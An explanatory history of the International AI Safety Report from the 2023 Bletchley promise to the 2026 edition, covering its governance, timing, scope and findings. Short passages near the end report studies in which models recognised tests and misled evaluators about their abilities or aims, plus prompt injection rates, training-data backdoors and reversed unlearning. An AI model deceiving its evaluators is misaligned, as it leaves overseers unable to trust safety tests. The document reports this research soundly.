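# The International AI Safety Report: how a promise made at Bletchley Park was kept, 2023–2026

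## What governments promised at Bletchley Park in November 2023

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on what the most capable AI systems can do and what risks they pose. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and staff at the UK government's AI institute organise the work. Governments agreed to support the report in November 2023, at the first AI Safety Summit. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. The United States declined to back the second edition, which appeared in February 2026.

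At the same summits, governments and companies also made promises about their behaviour, such as testing new models before release. Whether a report was delivered is much easier to check, so the promise of a report is a convenient starting point for anyone who wants to know which pledges governments keep. Checking it still requires attention to wording, because British officials described the promise in several slightly different ways within a few days.

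### The summit and its subject

Rishi Sunak, then UK Prime Minister, convened the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the English country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) counts about 150 participants: ministers, company executives, academics and people from civil society. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 27 governments besides the host, including the United States and China. It also names AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Tencent, and international bodies such as the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

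Officials confined the agenda to "frontier AI". The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines this as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the time. In late 2023 this chiefly meant the large language models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, according to the government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*. The organisers focused on misuse, such as a model helping someone to carry out a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control over advanced systems. They left bias, misinformation and job losses mostly to other forums.

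Much of this focus came from a July 2023 research paper by people at AI developers and policy organisations. The paper defined frontier AI as models whose capabilities could pose severe risks to public safety, as lawyers noted in Bristows' *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*. The summit's definition instead covers any model at least as capable as the best current models, whether or not anyone has shown it to be dangerous. The set of frontier models therefore changes with every major release, and any scientific account of it quickly goes out of date.

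### The Declaration's two agenda items

On the first day of the summit, the UK government published the text the countries had agreed, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Such a declaration is a political statement that no parliament ratifies and no court can enforce. This one includes no penalties or inspectors, and the only date it gives is 2024, when the countries hoped to meet again. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* describes the process as aiming for largely voluntary agreement on how to assess and reduce AI risk.

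Towards the end of the Declaration, the countries set out an agenda with two items. One was to identify the safety risks that concern them all, build a shared scientific understanding of those risks, and go on "sustaining that understanding as capabilities continue to increase", as part of a wider global effort to understand what AI does to societies. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a later assessment from a London defence think tank, puts this aim first among the summit series' ambitions and treats the report as the means of achieving it.

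The other item is about policy and is far more hedged. The countries would work on "building respective risk-based policies across our countries", where "respective" means that each government writes its own. They would collaborate "as appropriate", and they recognised that approaches may differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks. The examples are still fairly concrete: more transparency from companies, metrics for evaluating models, tools for safety testing, and more expertise inside government.

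The same unevenness appears earlier in the Declaration, where the countries resolve to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The qualifier applies only to acting. This may not mean much, since diplomats use such phrases by habit and "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" occurs five times in the Declaration. But none of the five is in the agenda item on shared understanding.

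Participants also discussed stronger measures. According to the UK government's summary, several thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Some suggested that developers might in certain circumstances have to prove a model safe before deploying it, or that governments should test models early in training. The participants promised none of these measures in November 2023 but agreed to return to the ideas at later summits.

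The promise of a report came a day after the Declaration, in a separate document. The closest the countries came in the Declaration itself was a resolution to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety.

### Where the idea came from

On 26 October, the week before the summit, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, told an audience at the Royal Society that he would propose a "truly global expert panel" to publish a "State of AI Science" report. The countries and organisations at the summit would nominate its members. He modelled the proposal on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. He argued that countries could not hope to address the risks together without a shared understanding of them.

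A week before the speech, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023) had made the same comparison. The Financial Times article, by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for an "IPCC for AI" and named the coming summit as the place to start. Suleyman saw strength in the climate panel's limited role of gathering others' findings without doing fundamental research of its own. He and Schmidt argued that a body that did no primary research and made no policy proposals would avoid the conflicts of interest that come with a more active role, and would be cheap to run.

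Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) set out a fuller design on 27 October in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. They wanted a new organisation with its own stable funding. It would report regularly, estimate when AI would reach technological milestones, help to produce common benchmarks, and protect intellectual property so that companies would share detailed information. Two of the signatories, Suleyman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, ran companies whose models such a body would assess, so they knew the subject unusually well and also had an interest in who did the assessing.

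The dates alone don't show whether the newspaper article influenced the speech. Governments then agreed to something much smaller than the organisation that Suleyman and his co-signatories had outlined. It kept the proposal's restraint about research and policy, but had no endowment, benchmarks or arrangement for confidential company data.

All these versions rest on one theory of how cooperation starts. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget and Dennis, 2024) stated it the following summer: experience with problems like climate change suggests that a shared, science-based picture is an important first step towards collective action. The evidence is only suggestive, because the theory rests on an analogy, and a well-made report could appear without collective action following.

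### The statement on the report, clause by clause

The UK government, as chair of the summit, recorded the promise in a one-page document of 2 November, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). According to its opening, the countries at the summit had "agreed to support" work on a report about what frontier AI can do and how it might cause harm. The report was to be independent and inclusive, with contributors from many countries.

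"Support" implies only a loose commitment, and other British accounts word it differently. In the UK government's summary of the summit, all countries in attendance "welcomed the UK's initiative". Speaking at the close, Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that every country had committed to nominate experts. By these accounts, the other governments took on little beyond nominating experts and offering goodwill, while the UK was responsible for producing the report.

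The clauses on who would do the work support this. The UK had already commissioned Bengio as chair by the time the statement appeared. He was a winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. A "diverse group of leading AI academics" would support him, though the statement didn't say how many. The UK would also set up the Secretariat, the staff supporting the chair and the panel.

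The Expert Advisory Panel was to be made up of representatives from the countries at the summit and from other partner countries. In his Royal Society speech, Sunak had said that government nominees would publish the report. By 2 November, the plan was for Bengio and his academics to write it and for the nominees to advise. Sunak repeated the old description in his closing speech, which obscured how much had changed. Governments would pick the advisers, but only one government had picked Bengio to lead the writing. The statement did not give the panel a vote on the text or set out what should happen if the panel and the chair disagreed.

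The report was to summarise the best existing research and identify priorities for further work, without producing new material. Its scope was to be "narrowly defined", covering the latest research on the risks and capabilities of frontier models. It was meant to inform national and international policy but would make no policy or regulatory recommendations. This mandate is narrower than the climate panel's, which, as Suleyman and Schmidt had pointed out, extends to options for adaptation and mitigation. Under the statement, the report was also to complement existing work at the UN, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, and the UN's advisory body on AI would draw on the report's analysis.

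The report was due ahead of the next AI Safety Summit, which could have meant either of two planned events. According to the UK government's press release of the same day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months, and France would host the next in-person summit in a year. The deadline was therefore about May or about November 2024, depending on which summit was meant.

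The UK did not specify a budget, a length or a schedule of editions. Sunak called Bengio's report "inaugural", so he evidently expected more than one, but the statement commits to only one publication.

### Who supported what

The statement on the report lists 29 countries and the European Union. The UK government's text of the Declaration originally listed all of these except Mexico, which matches the count James and Suleiman (2023) reported for Reuters in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*. A week later, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the minister said the Declaration was "signed by 28 governments", which matches the list only if the EU is not counted.

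| | Confirmed attendees, 31 October | Declaration, 1 November | Statement on the report, 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | no | yes | yes |
| Mexico | no | no | yes |
| New Zealand | yes | no (joined 23 October 2024) | no |

It is unclear why Mexico was missing on one day and present on the next, though a late arrival or a clerical error would explain it. The UK headed both lists "The countries represented were", so they record only who attended. Sunak and his ministers spoke of countries signing the Declaration, but for the report the UK published only its own statement that those present had agreed. "Thirty countries" is a fair shorthand, given a note under the list that "countries" can include international organisations. But their backing was weak, because a government could later let it lapse without formally withdrawing.

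### Two kinds of pledge and four tests

These documents contain two kinds of promise. A *deliverable pledge* is a promise to produce something specific, such as a report, so anyone can check whether it has appeared. A *conduct pledge* is a promise to act differently over time, such as by testing models before release or limiting what developers deploy. The Declaration's item on national policies is a conduct pledge. So is the plan in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to without setting a deadline.

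One willing government can pay for a deliverable and see it through to completion. Good conduct has no completion date and usually depends on several parties at once, any of which can stop quietly. Outsiders often need access to a ministry or a company to know whether those parties are still keeping their promises.

In promising a State of the Science report, governments mostly committed to producing a document, and Bengio could finish a first edition and hand it over. But keeping a shared understanding current as the models improve means funding the work every year, through elections and changes of minister, which is much closer to a commitment about how governments will act.

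The November 2023 wording provides four tests of whether the promised report was delivered as described. They do not measure whether ministers read it.

1. Was it on time? The strict deadline is the Korean summit, due within six months. The lenient one is the French summit, due in a year. A shortened version in time for Korea would raise a further question, since the UK had not specified how complete the report must be.

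2. Did it keep to the promised scope? It should review existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, point to research priorities and make no policy recommendations. The authors could fail by telling governments what to do, or by letting the subject spread to AI in general.

3. Was it independent of governments? The UK put the word in the statement and did not define it. Since the UK also chose the chair and supplied the staff, the useful thing to find out is whether any government could block or rewrite a finding. Independence from AI companies, which Suleyman and colleagues had asked for when they wrote of freedom from "commercial bias", is a separate matter on which the statement has no clause.

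4. Was it sustained? This is the least exact of the four, because it rests on a stated intention and has neither a number nor a date attached. Further editions at a pace that keeps up with the models would count in favour. So would continued support from the thirty parties listed in 2023, and the loss of a major one would count against, even if the editions kept coming.

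## The interim report and the first full report, November 2023 to January 2025

The statement of November 2023 left open how Bengio would write a report with advisers from thirty governments, and who would decide if they disagreed. The UK government answered both questions on 1 February 2024 in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document of principles and procedures. These rules governed the interim report of May 2024 and the first full report of January 2025.

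### Who wrote, who advised and who decided

As Chair, Bengio had the final say on the report's scope, writers, content and wording. He appointed a group to write the text and a group of senior advisers, mostly professors, to guide the drafting.

Governments and international organisations nominated the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, who were to meet at least twice while each version was being written and comment on drafts. They had no vote. The Secretariat, based at the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), recruited the writers, convened the panel, collected the panel's comments and coordinated the edits that followed. It also advised Bengio on whom to appoint and how to make the text suitable for policymakers. These powers were modest on paper, although collating comments and coordinating edits can give people a fair amount of influence over a long text.

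If panel members disagreed, Bengio and the Secretariat would first try to bring them to a common view. If that failed, Bengio would decide. The panel would then see a near-final version, and any member who still disagreed could have their objection noted in a footnote or appendix. A government's nominee could therefore record an objection but could not block or rewrite a finding. At least on paper, this made the report independent of governments, and it may have helped Bengio finish it.

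The UK government sometimes described the panel's role in ways that did not match the procedures. Its announcement of the panel, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, quoted Bengio as promising that the Bletchley countries would "all have a hand in its writing". Its web page for the interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, credited the panel with overseeing the work. Under the procedures, the panel neither wrote the report nor oversaw the work. The page for the full version, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), claimed that industry and government had no influence over the content. That is too strong, because government officials sat on the panel and commented on drafts, and a government institute coordinated the edits. It would be more accurate to say that no government controlled the content.

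The panel began with nominees from 30 countries (the 29 in the November statement plus New Zealand), the EU and the UN. The OECD joined later. The UK government listed the members on a separate page, also titled *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Some were officials, such as Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce. Others were scientists, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and a few came from business, including Hiroaki Kitano, Sony's chief technology officer.

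The principles repeated the ban on policy recommendations and required the writers to say where experts agreed, where they disagreed and why. Because the field moves quickly, the writers could use high-quality sources that had not been peer reviewed. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim report itself, lists the signs of quality they looked for, including a fair discussion of objections, a clear account of methods and their limits, and influence among other scientists. In the reference list, an asterisk marks anything that an AI company published and any preprint with at least half its authors at such companies. This helps sceptical readers because much of the evidence on the most advanced models comes from the companies that sell them.

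### The timetable and the dates of publication

The February document scheduled one version of the report for the second quarter of 2024 and another, building on it, for the fourth quarter.

The interim report came out on 17 May 2024, halfway through the quarter in which it was due and the week before the AI summit in Seoul. The first full report came out on 29 January 2025, about four weeks late.

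The UK had promised a report "ahead of the next AI Safety Summit". On the strictest reading, it kept that promise after six and a half months with an interim report that the Chair considered unfinished. The complete report took almost fifteen months.

The French summit was the more lenient deadline, and the organisers met it only because France held the summit later than first planned. In the February 2024 press release from the UK government, Bengio still expected the summit "later this year". It took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to a letter from Kyle (2025), the British technology secretary, to a parliamentary committee. The full report came out twelve days before the summit. If France had held the summit about a year after Bletchley, as originally planned, the report would have missed it by a couple of months.

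On the day the interim report appeared, the UK government announced in *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* that it expected the final report by the end of 2024 and that the report should be ready for the French summit. After Seoul, Bengio (2024) mentioned only the summit in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website, and said it would take place the following February.

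When the full report appeared, officials gave no reason for the missed quarter in the UK government's press release (*First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*) or in Kyle's letter. The obvious explanation is that nobody needed the report in December, because the summit was in February. The writing period ended within the quarter, on 5 December 2024, but the report was published eight weeks later.

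### The interim report, May 2024

The interim report runs to 90 pages, plus about 40 pages of references. The official count of contributors is 75, including 32 panel members, 26 senior advisers and 16 writers. In a closing note, Bengio wrote that the short time had left many important issues "unaddressed or only covered briefly". He wanted the next version to properly cover two of them, unequal access to AI around the world and AI's effect on the environment.

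To avoid conflicts of interest, Bengio had also taken no input from private-sector representatives and consulted only a few civil society organisations. This rule did not cover the panel, whose members governments chose, and Japan had chosen an executive from Sony. He acknowledged that excluding companies was a drawback, since they do much of the research on the risks of their own models, and he invited them to submit evidence for the full report.

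The interim report used the term "general-purpose AI", meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, instead of "frontier AI". The change was smaller than the new term suggests, because the report concentrated on systems at least as capable as the best of the day, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3, and the summit had defined frontier AI in much the same way. The report left out autonomous weapons and AI built for a single task.

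The range of harms, however, grew to include bias, misinformation and job losses, which the Bletchley agenda had mostly left out. The report also covered privacy, copyright, energy use and the concentration of the market in a few firms. This breadth is consistent with the November statement's promise to review the risks of frontier AI, which did not specify the risks, but it fits less well with the "narrowly defined scope" in the same statement.

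The interim report stated that the computing power used to train leading AI models had been growing about fourfold a year, and the amount of training data about two and a half times. Better algorithms also made the same computing power go 1.5 to 3 times as far each year. Together, the growth in computing power and the gain in efficiency increased the effective computing power for training six to twelve times a year. The report attributed most of the recent improvement in AI to this growth, which researchers call scaling. It also listed bottlenecks that could slow scaling, including shortages of data, chips and electricity.

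The interim report found a fair amount of agreement about what AI systems could do in May 2024. Most experts accepted that the models could hold a fluent conversation, write short programs and solve textbook problems in mathematics and science. Most also accepted that the models could not reliably avoid false statements, use robots to do household tasks or come up with entirely new complex ideas.

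The writers then sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" risks, meaning those that arise from widespread adoption. They considered scams and fake sexual images well documented. They saw no substantial evidence yet that AI could automate sophisticated cyber attacks, and no clear evidence that it helped anyone to obtain a biological pathogen more easily than an internet search would. The few studies on pathogens offered little reassurance, because researchers had hardly begun to assess larger future threats.

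The report found that no known safety method gave strong assurance against harm. Developers train AI models on data instead of programming them line by line, so even they understand little of what happens inside. Evaluators mostly test a model by trying various inputs and seeing how it responds. The report called these tests spot checks and said that they often miss hazards, and that companies often gave outside auditors too little access to do better. Developers can also train a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave so that it learns to resist them, but attackers could usually find other inputs that worked, with low to moderate effort.

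The writers kept to the ban on policy recommendations nearly everywhere. They came closest to breaking it in the conclusion, where they argued that the precautionary principle implied an "urgent need to broker consensus" and to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. A strict reader could call that a recommendation, although the writers called only for research and discussion and did not propose a law.

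### What changed in the first full report

The full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) is about two and a half times as long as the interim version. The figures below come from the two reports. The numbers of writers, advisers and companies are counts from the published lists of names.

| | Interim report | First full report |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 17 May 2024 | 29 January 2025 |
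| Experts, by the report's own count | 75 | 96 |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 30 countries, EU, UN | 30 countries, EU, UN, OECD |
| Writers, including the lead writer | 16 | 29 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 |
| Pages before the references | 90 | 229 |
| Companies listed as reviewers | none | 14 |

Of the 96 contributors, governments and international bodies nominated only the 33 on the panel. Most of the rest were writers, over whom Bengio had the final say, and senior advisers, whom he appointed. In its press release, the UK government rounded the total up to "100 world-leading AI experts put forward by 30 countries" and the international bodies. *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), published by Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, contains a similar claim. How the contributors were chosen matters to anyone judging the report's independence from governments.

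The reviewers now included 14 companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. OpenAI is not on the list. Nineteen civil society organisations also reviewed the text. Bengio and the writers decided what to do with the comments, so the companies' influence was limited in the same way as that of the government nominees. Still, their involvement makes the later claim of no industry influence hard to take literally.

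In line with Bengio's two requests in the interim report, the section on the environment grew from at most two pages to about eleven, and the one on the global divide in AI research from about one page to four. The full report also added a section on open-weight models, whose learned parameters, or "weights", anyone can download. The interim report had set this subject aside in May. Outside researchers can study an open-weight model more easily and find its flaws, but the developer can never recall the copies if it proves dangerous. According to the full report, there was broad agreement by January that such a release should be judged by how much it raises or lowers a risk compared with what people can already do with closed models or other technology.

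The main findings from May mostly stood, but the evidence on several risks had grown more worrying. Researchers had built AI systems that could find and exploit some software vulnerabilities on their own. With human help, one had discovered a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. In new experiments on planning the production of biological weapons, an AI system sometimes did better than human experts with internet access. One major developer had raised its assessment of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". The International AI Safety Report cautioned that making such a weapon still takes a lot of resources and skill, and that much of the relevant research is classified.

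The report also described two changes in how developers were working. Companies had begun to invest heavily in agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. Developers had also found that a trained model gives better answers if it can use more computation on each problem, for example by writing out a long chain of intermediate steps. This approach, called inference scaling, weakened one reason for expecting a slowdown, because progress no longer depended only on larger training runs.

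### The evidence dilemma

The best-developed new idea in the full report is the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities sometimes improve quickly and unexpectedly, so policymakers often have to decide what to do about a risk before scientists have much evidence on it. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared for the harm or unable to prevent it.

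The report's example is cheating with AI in education, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. A ministry that commissioned a careful study at the start of that year would have received the results after the problem had spread. The damage from cheating is limited and teachers can adapt, so waiting was tolerable. The same delay would be much more serious for a risk such as an AI-assisted biological attack.

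Developers also know far more about their models than governments or outside researchers do, especially before release, and they often share little, citing commercial and safety reasons. Some of the missing evidence may therefore already exist inside companies. This suggests that governments could ease the dilemma somewhat by obtaining better information before deciding whether to act or wait.

The report described two approaches that companies and governments were developing, and said only that they "may reduce" the dilemma. One is to decide in advance which test results will trigger which precautions, so that nobody has to argue about the response after a warning arrives. The other is to require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it, whereas under the first approach a release goes ahead unless someone finds a danger. Both depend on good tests, and the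 report had just described the existing ones as spot checks that often miss hazards.

As the rules required, the report recommended neither acting early nor waiting. But it says that acting too early mostly wastes effort, while waiting may do irreversible harm, and a reader who accepts those terms will lean towards acting. Someone more worried about regulation would add the benefits that people lose when rules delay a useful technology. The report left benefits outside its scope and stated openly that policymakers would need to weigh them as well.

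Parts of the 229-page report were out of date by the time it was published, eight weeks after the writing ended on 5 December. This was an early sign of how hard it would be to keep the shared understanding current. During those weeks, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model called o3. Bengio added a note in his own name explaining that o3 clearly outperformed earlier models on some of the field's hardest tests of programming and reasoning. One result was a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he, like many experts, had until recently thought out of reach. There was no public information yet on how o3 performed in real work. He advised readers to bear in mind that AI had advanced since the experts wrote the report's risk assessments.

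### Where the experts disagreed

In both versions, the contributors said they still disagreed on questions "minor and major". They disagreed most sharply about the pace of progress, with some expecting slow improvement and others thinking that extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. Much of this disagreement was about whether developers could overcome the models' remaining weaknesses, such as unreliability, by adding more resources and refining known methods. If they could, fast progress would depend mainly on money, chips and power, but if the weaknesses required new scientific breakthroughs, nobody could predict the timing.

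Experts were just as divided on loss of control, meaning AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They broadly agreed that the systems of the time lacked the ability to do this. Some thought it implausible over the next several years, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. On jobs, the report said that many people could lose their current work, and that many economists expected new jobs to make up for some or possibly all of the losses.

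The interim report had noted that experts often disagree in this way about severe risks because they have different expectations about how fast AI will improve, what society will do to limit the risks, and how well those efforts will work. Two people who agree on every technical point can still reach opposite conclusions if only one of them trusts governments to respond in time, and more laboratory research would not settle that disagreement.

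The promise at Bletchley had been a shared understanding. The writers reported considerable agreement about current systems and described the disagreements about future ones. That is less than some ministers may have hoped for, but it follows the February principles, under which the writers were to present such debates objectively.

Formal dissent was rare. The interim report's "Differing views" page has two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member of the panel. In one he objected that the tone was excessively negative. He worried that readers might think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then take less notice. In the other he asked for future versions to cover the effects of generative AI on information, education and democracy, and the range of regulatory approaches that could reduce the risks. He also called the lack of attention to human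 rights assessments a significant omission. His request on regulation was awkward for Bengio, because a survey of regulatory options would have come close to recommending policy, which the report was barred from doing.

No other panel member had an objection noted, including those from China and the United States. They may have been satisfied, or they may have thought a note in an appendix was not worth the trouble. In the UK government's press release for the interim report, Yi Zeng, the Chinese member, said he was glad that the writers had taken up his major suggestions. Press releases tend to quote praise, but his remark does suggest that members could get changes during drafting and had less need to protest at the end. The full report's table of contents lists no "Differing views" section, but the procedures also allowed footnotes, so this alone does not show that the whole panel agreed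 with the text.

### A new government, the staff and the money

Between the interim and full reports, Labour won the general election of July 2024 and replaced Sunak's Conservative government, which had commissioned the work. The new ministers could have let the project lapse, since no law or treaty required it.

The new government kept the report going. On 16 August 2024, about six weeks after the election, the technology department's commercial team published a contract award for it on the government's procurement site (Find Tender, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, 2024). The notice is weak evidence of a fresh decision, because such notices can appear well after officials have chosen a supplier. Kyle's letter sending the finished report to the House of Commons science and technology committee in January 2025 is better evidence. He opened with his government's plan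 for economic growth through AI, then presented the report as part of building public trust. He also described it as delivering on the mandate from Bletchley, and so took responsibility for a promise his opponents had made.

The permanent staff was small. The full report lists ten people in the Secretariat, eight at AISI and two at Mila. The scientific lead, Sören Mindermann, also came from Mila, and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center was lead writer for both versions.

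The cost is harder to establish, because the government announced no budget for either version in its press releases. The nearest available figure is for the following edition, when the department hired Mila to find and recruit the experts. The procurement tracker in Stotles' *International Resource* lists that contract at £720,000. The department stated in the official notice, Find Tender's *International Resource* (2025), that Bengio and Mila had also delivered the first two versions, so an earlier arrangement of roughly that size is plausible but unconfirmed. The figure would not include the pay of the civil servants at AISI. The two-day Bletchley summit, where the report was promised, cost the department £27.7 million, according to DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. Even if the report cost several times as much as the Mila contract, it cost far less than the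 summit.

The arrangements for continuing the reports were less definite. In February 2024 the government hoped to announce a plan for later reports before the second version came out. On the day the full report appeared, the government promised to keep running the Secretariat until participants agreed on a suitable long-term international home, and said that Bengio would stay on as Chair for 2025. The full report states that the scope of any future reports was "not yet decided".

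## The updates and the second edition, February 2025 to December 2026

In November 2023 the UK committed to one report. In the year after delivering it, Bengio's team published two Key Updates, in October and November 2025, and a second edition on 3 February 2026. By then the United States no longer backed the work, and the series still had no permanent host.

### A temporary home and a longer term for the Chair

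The UK committed to running the Secretariat, with no end date, until the participants found it a long-term home. On its web page for the report, the UK government said it had agreed this with the participating countries. In a press release, it added that the choice of home would be informed by talks elsewhere, including those under the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital technology, and in the network of national AI safety institutes. France's minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, said in the same release that the work had to continue for the long term. Neither she nor the British minister named a body that might take it on.

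A year later, the UK was still the host. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026) said in its announcement of the second edition that the Secretariat was based in AISI, which ministers had by then renamed the AI Security Institute. The staff had grown from ten people to fourteen, with nine at AISI and five at Mila, and the British Crown owned the copyright. But the series had moved slightly away from government. Officials had withdrawn their web page for the 2025 report and directed readers to a separate website, where they said updates and future reports would appear.

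Bengio's position was just as provisional. The UK had announced him as Chair "for 2025", and he was still Chair when the second edition came out. This was a modest extension, since most of the work on that edition fell within 2025. It is unclear how long he will stay.

The series has kept the same Chair throughout, but its lead writers changed for the second edition. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who had led the writing and the science of the first full report, planned the second edition between February and July 2025 and then became consultants. Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria took over as lead writers.

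### Why the team began to publish updates

The first Key Update came out on 15 October 2025, according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). In the update's foreword, Bengio wrote that AI was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", because significant changes could happen within months and sometimes weeks.

Bengio and the two lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, gave an example in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, a newspaper-style essay published the same day. When the first full report appeared, reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were new and nobody knew what they would lead to. Nine months later, the three wrote, millions of people were using them every day.

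The updates were quicker to produce partly because they were smaller. Eighteen people wrote the first and thirteen the second, and each covered only part of what the full report covers. They also seem to have had a lighter review. The acknowledgements list five outside commentators for the first update and three for the second, whereas dozens of organisations and individuals reviewed the second edition. The Expert Advisory Panel gave technical feedback on both updates.

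### The first Key Update: capabilities

Most of the first update covers improvements in reasoning models. Developers had previously relied mainly on building larger models with more data and computing power. By 2025, many of the biggest gains came from reinforcement learning after the main training run. In this method, the model attempts a problem, and a correct answer strengthens the approach that produced it. The method works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, and the largest improvements were in those fields.

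In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, very hard questions that experts wrote in more than a hundred subjects, the best score rose from under 5% for models released in early 2024 to about 26% in August 2025. The writers also reported the 50% time horizon. Researchers time skilled people on a range of software and reasoning tasks, then find the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. For the best systems it had grown in a year from 18 minutes to more than two hours.

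The writers gave almost as much space to reasons for doubting such scores. Test questions often leak into training data, so a model may have memorised the answers. One analysis of a popular programming test found that models reproduced up to 35% of the problem text word for word, compared with 18% for similar tests. Another study found some reasoning models did up to 65% worse when researchers rephrased the questions. On realistic workplace tasks, such as simulated customer service, success rates were below 40%. A policymaker could therefore trust the direction of the trend more than any single number.

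The update also covered what these gains meant for risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each released new models with extra safeguards, because their own tests could no longer rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The companies added the safeguards without having shown that the models were dangerous, which is close to what the first full report had called the evidence dilemma.

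The writers also reported that in a few laboratory studies, models had recognised that they were being tested and had given answers that misled the evaluators about their abilities or aims. They stressed that it was uncertain whether this would matter outside the laboratory. If it does, much of the other evidence is weaker, because governments and companies rely on such tests to judge what a model can do.

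### The second Key Update: safeguards

The next update, dated 25 November 2025 in *Second key update* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025), covers how developers try to prevent harm. Its main idea is "defence-in-depth", which means using several imperfect safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. A developer might remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen users' requests and the model's answers, and watch for misuse after release, with society's ability to absorb a shock as the last defence.

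The argument for layering depends on the layers failing independently. If four filters each miss one attack in ten, and the misses are unrelated, only one attack in ten thousand gets through all of them. If one trick defeats all four, the additional layers give no extra protection against it. Bengio and his co-writers claimed only that layering can offer much stronger protection.

The report cited plenty of evidence that single layers of protection fail. In a prompt injection attack, someone gives a model an input designed to get round its safeguards. By developers' own figures, the success rate of these attacks fell over time, but an attacker with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. Attackers could also plant a hidden weakness during training with as few as 250 malicious documents. Researchers had tried to make open-weight models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but others had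 reversed this by retraining the models on fewer than 100 examples. Removing dangerous material from the data before training seemed to work better, though developers can hardly check every document in such large collections.

The update also counted at least 12 companies with Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, documents in which developers set out how they will test their models and respond to the risks. The number had more than doubled during 2025, though a published framework is limited evidence of what a company does in practice.

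The two updates reduced the problem of delay but did not solve it. The first came eight and a half months after the January report, a long time in a field that the team itself said could change within weeks. The second edition came ten weeks after the second update and used evidence published before December 2025, so it was about two months out of date when published, much like its predecessor.

### The second edition: who wrote it and what changed

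The second edition is about a third shorter than the first full report. It has about 200 pages and 1,451 references, according to techUK's *The release of the international AI safety report 2026* (2026). The table is based on the published lists of names and the tables of contents.

| | First full report | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 29 January 2025 | 3 February 2026 |
| Pages before the references | 229 | 156 |
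| Writers, including lead writers | 29 | 33 |
| Senior advisers | 32 | 24 |
| Countries on the Expert Advisory Panel | 30 | 29 |
| Companies listed as reviewers | 14 | 18 |
| Civil society organisations listed as reviewers | 19 | 30 |

The new list of reviewers included OpenAI, which had not reviewed the first full report, but not Zhipu, the Chinese developer that had reviewed it.

In their introduction, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) described a "writing team" of over 100 independent experts that included the government nominees. Elsewhere they gave its size as over 30 and treated the nominees as reviewers, which fits the lists of names. The rules on independence were much the same as before.

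The most important editorial change was a narrower scope. The new edition concentrates on "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The name is slightly misleading, because some of these risks, such as fraud with AI-generated voices and images, were already causing documented harm. The edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, and it no longer has a section on the global divide in AI research. The first full report, a year earlier, had expanded its coverage of the environment and the research divide at Bengio's own request.

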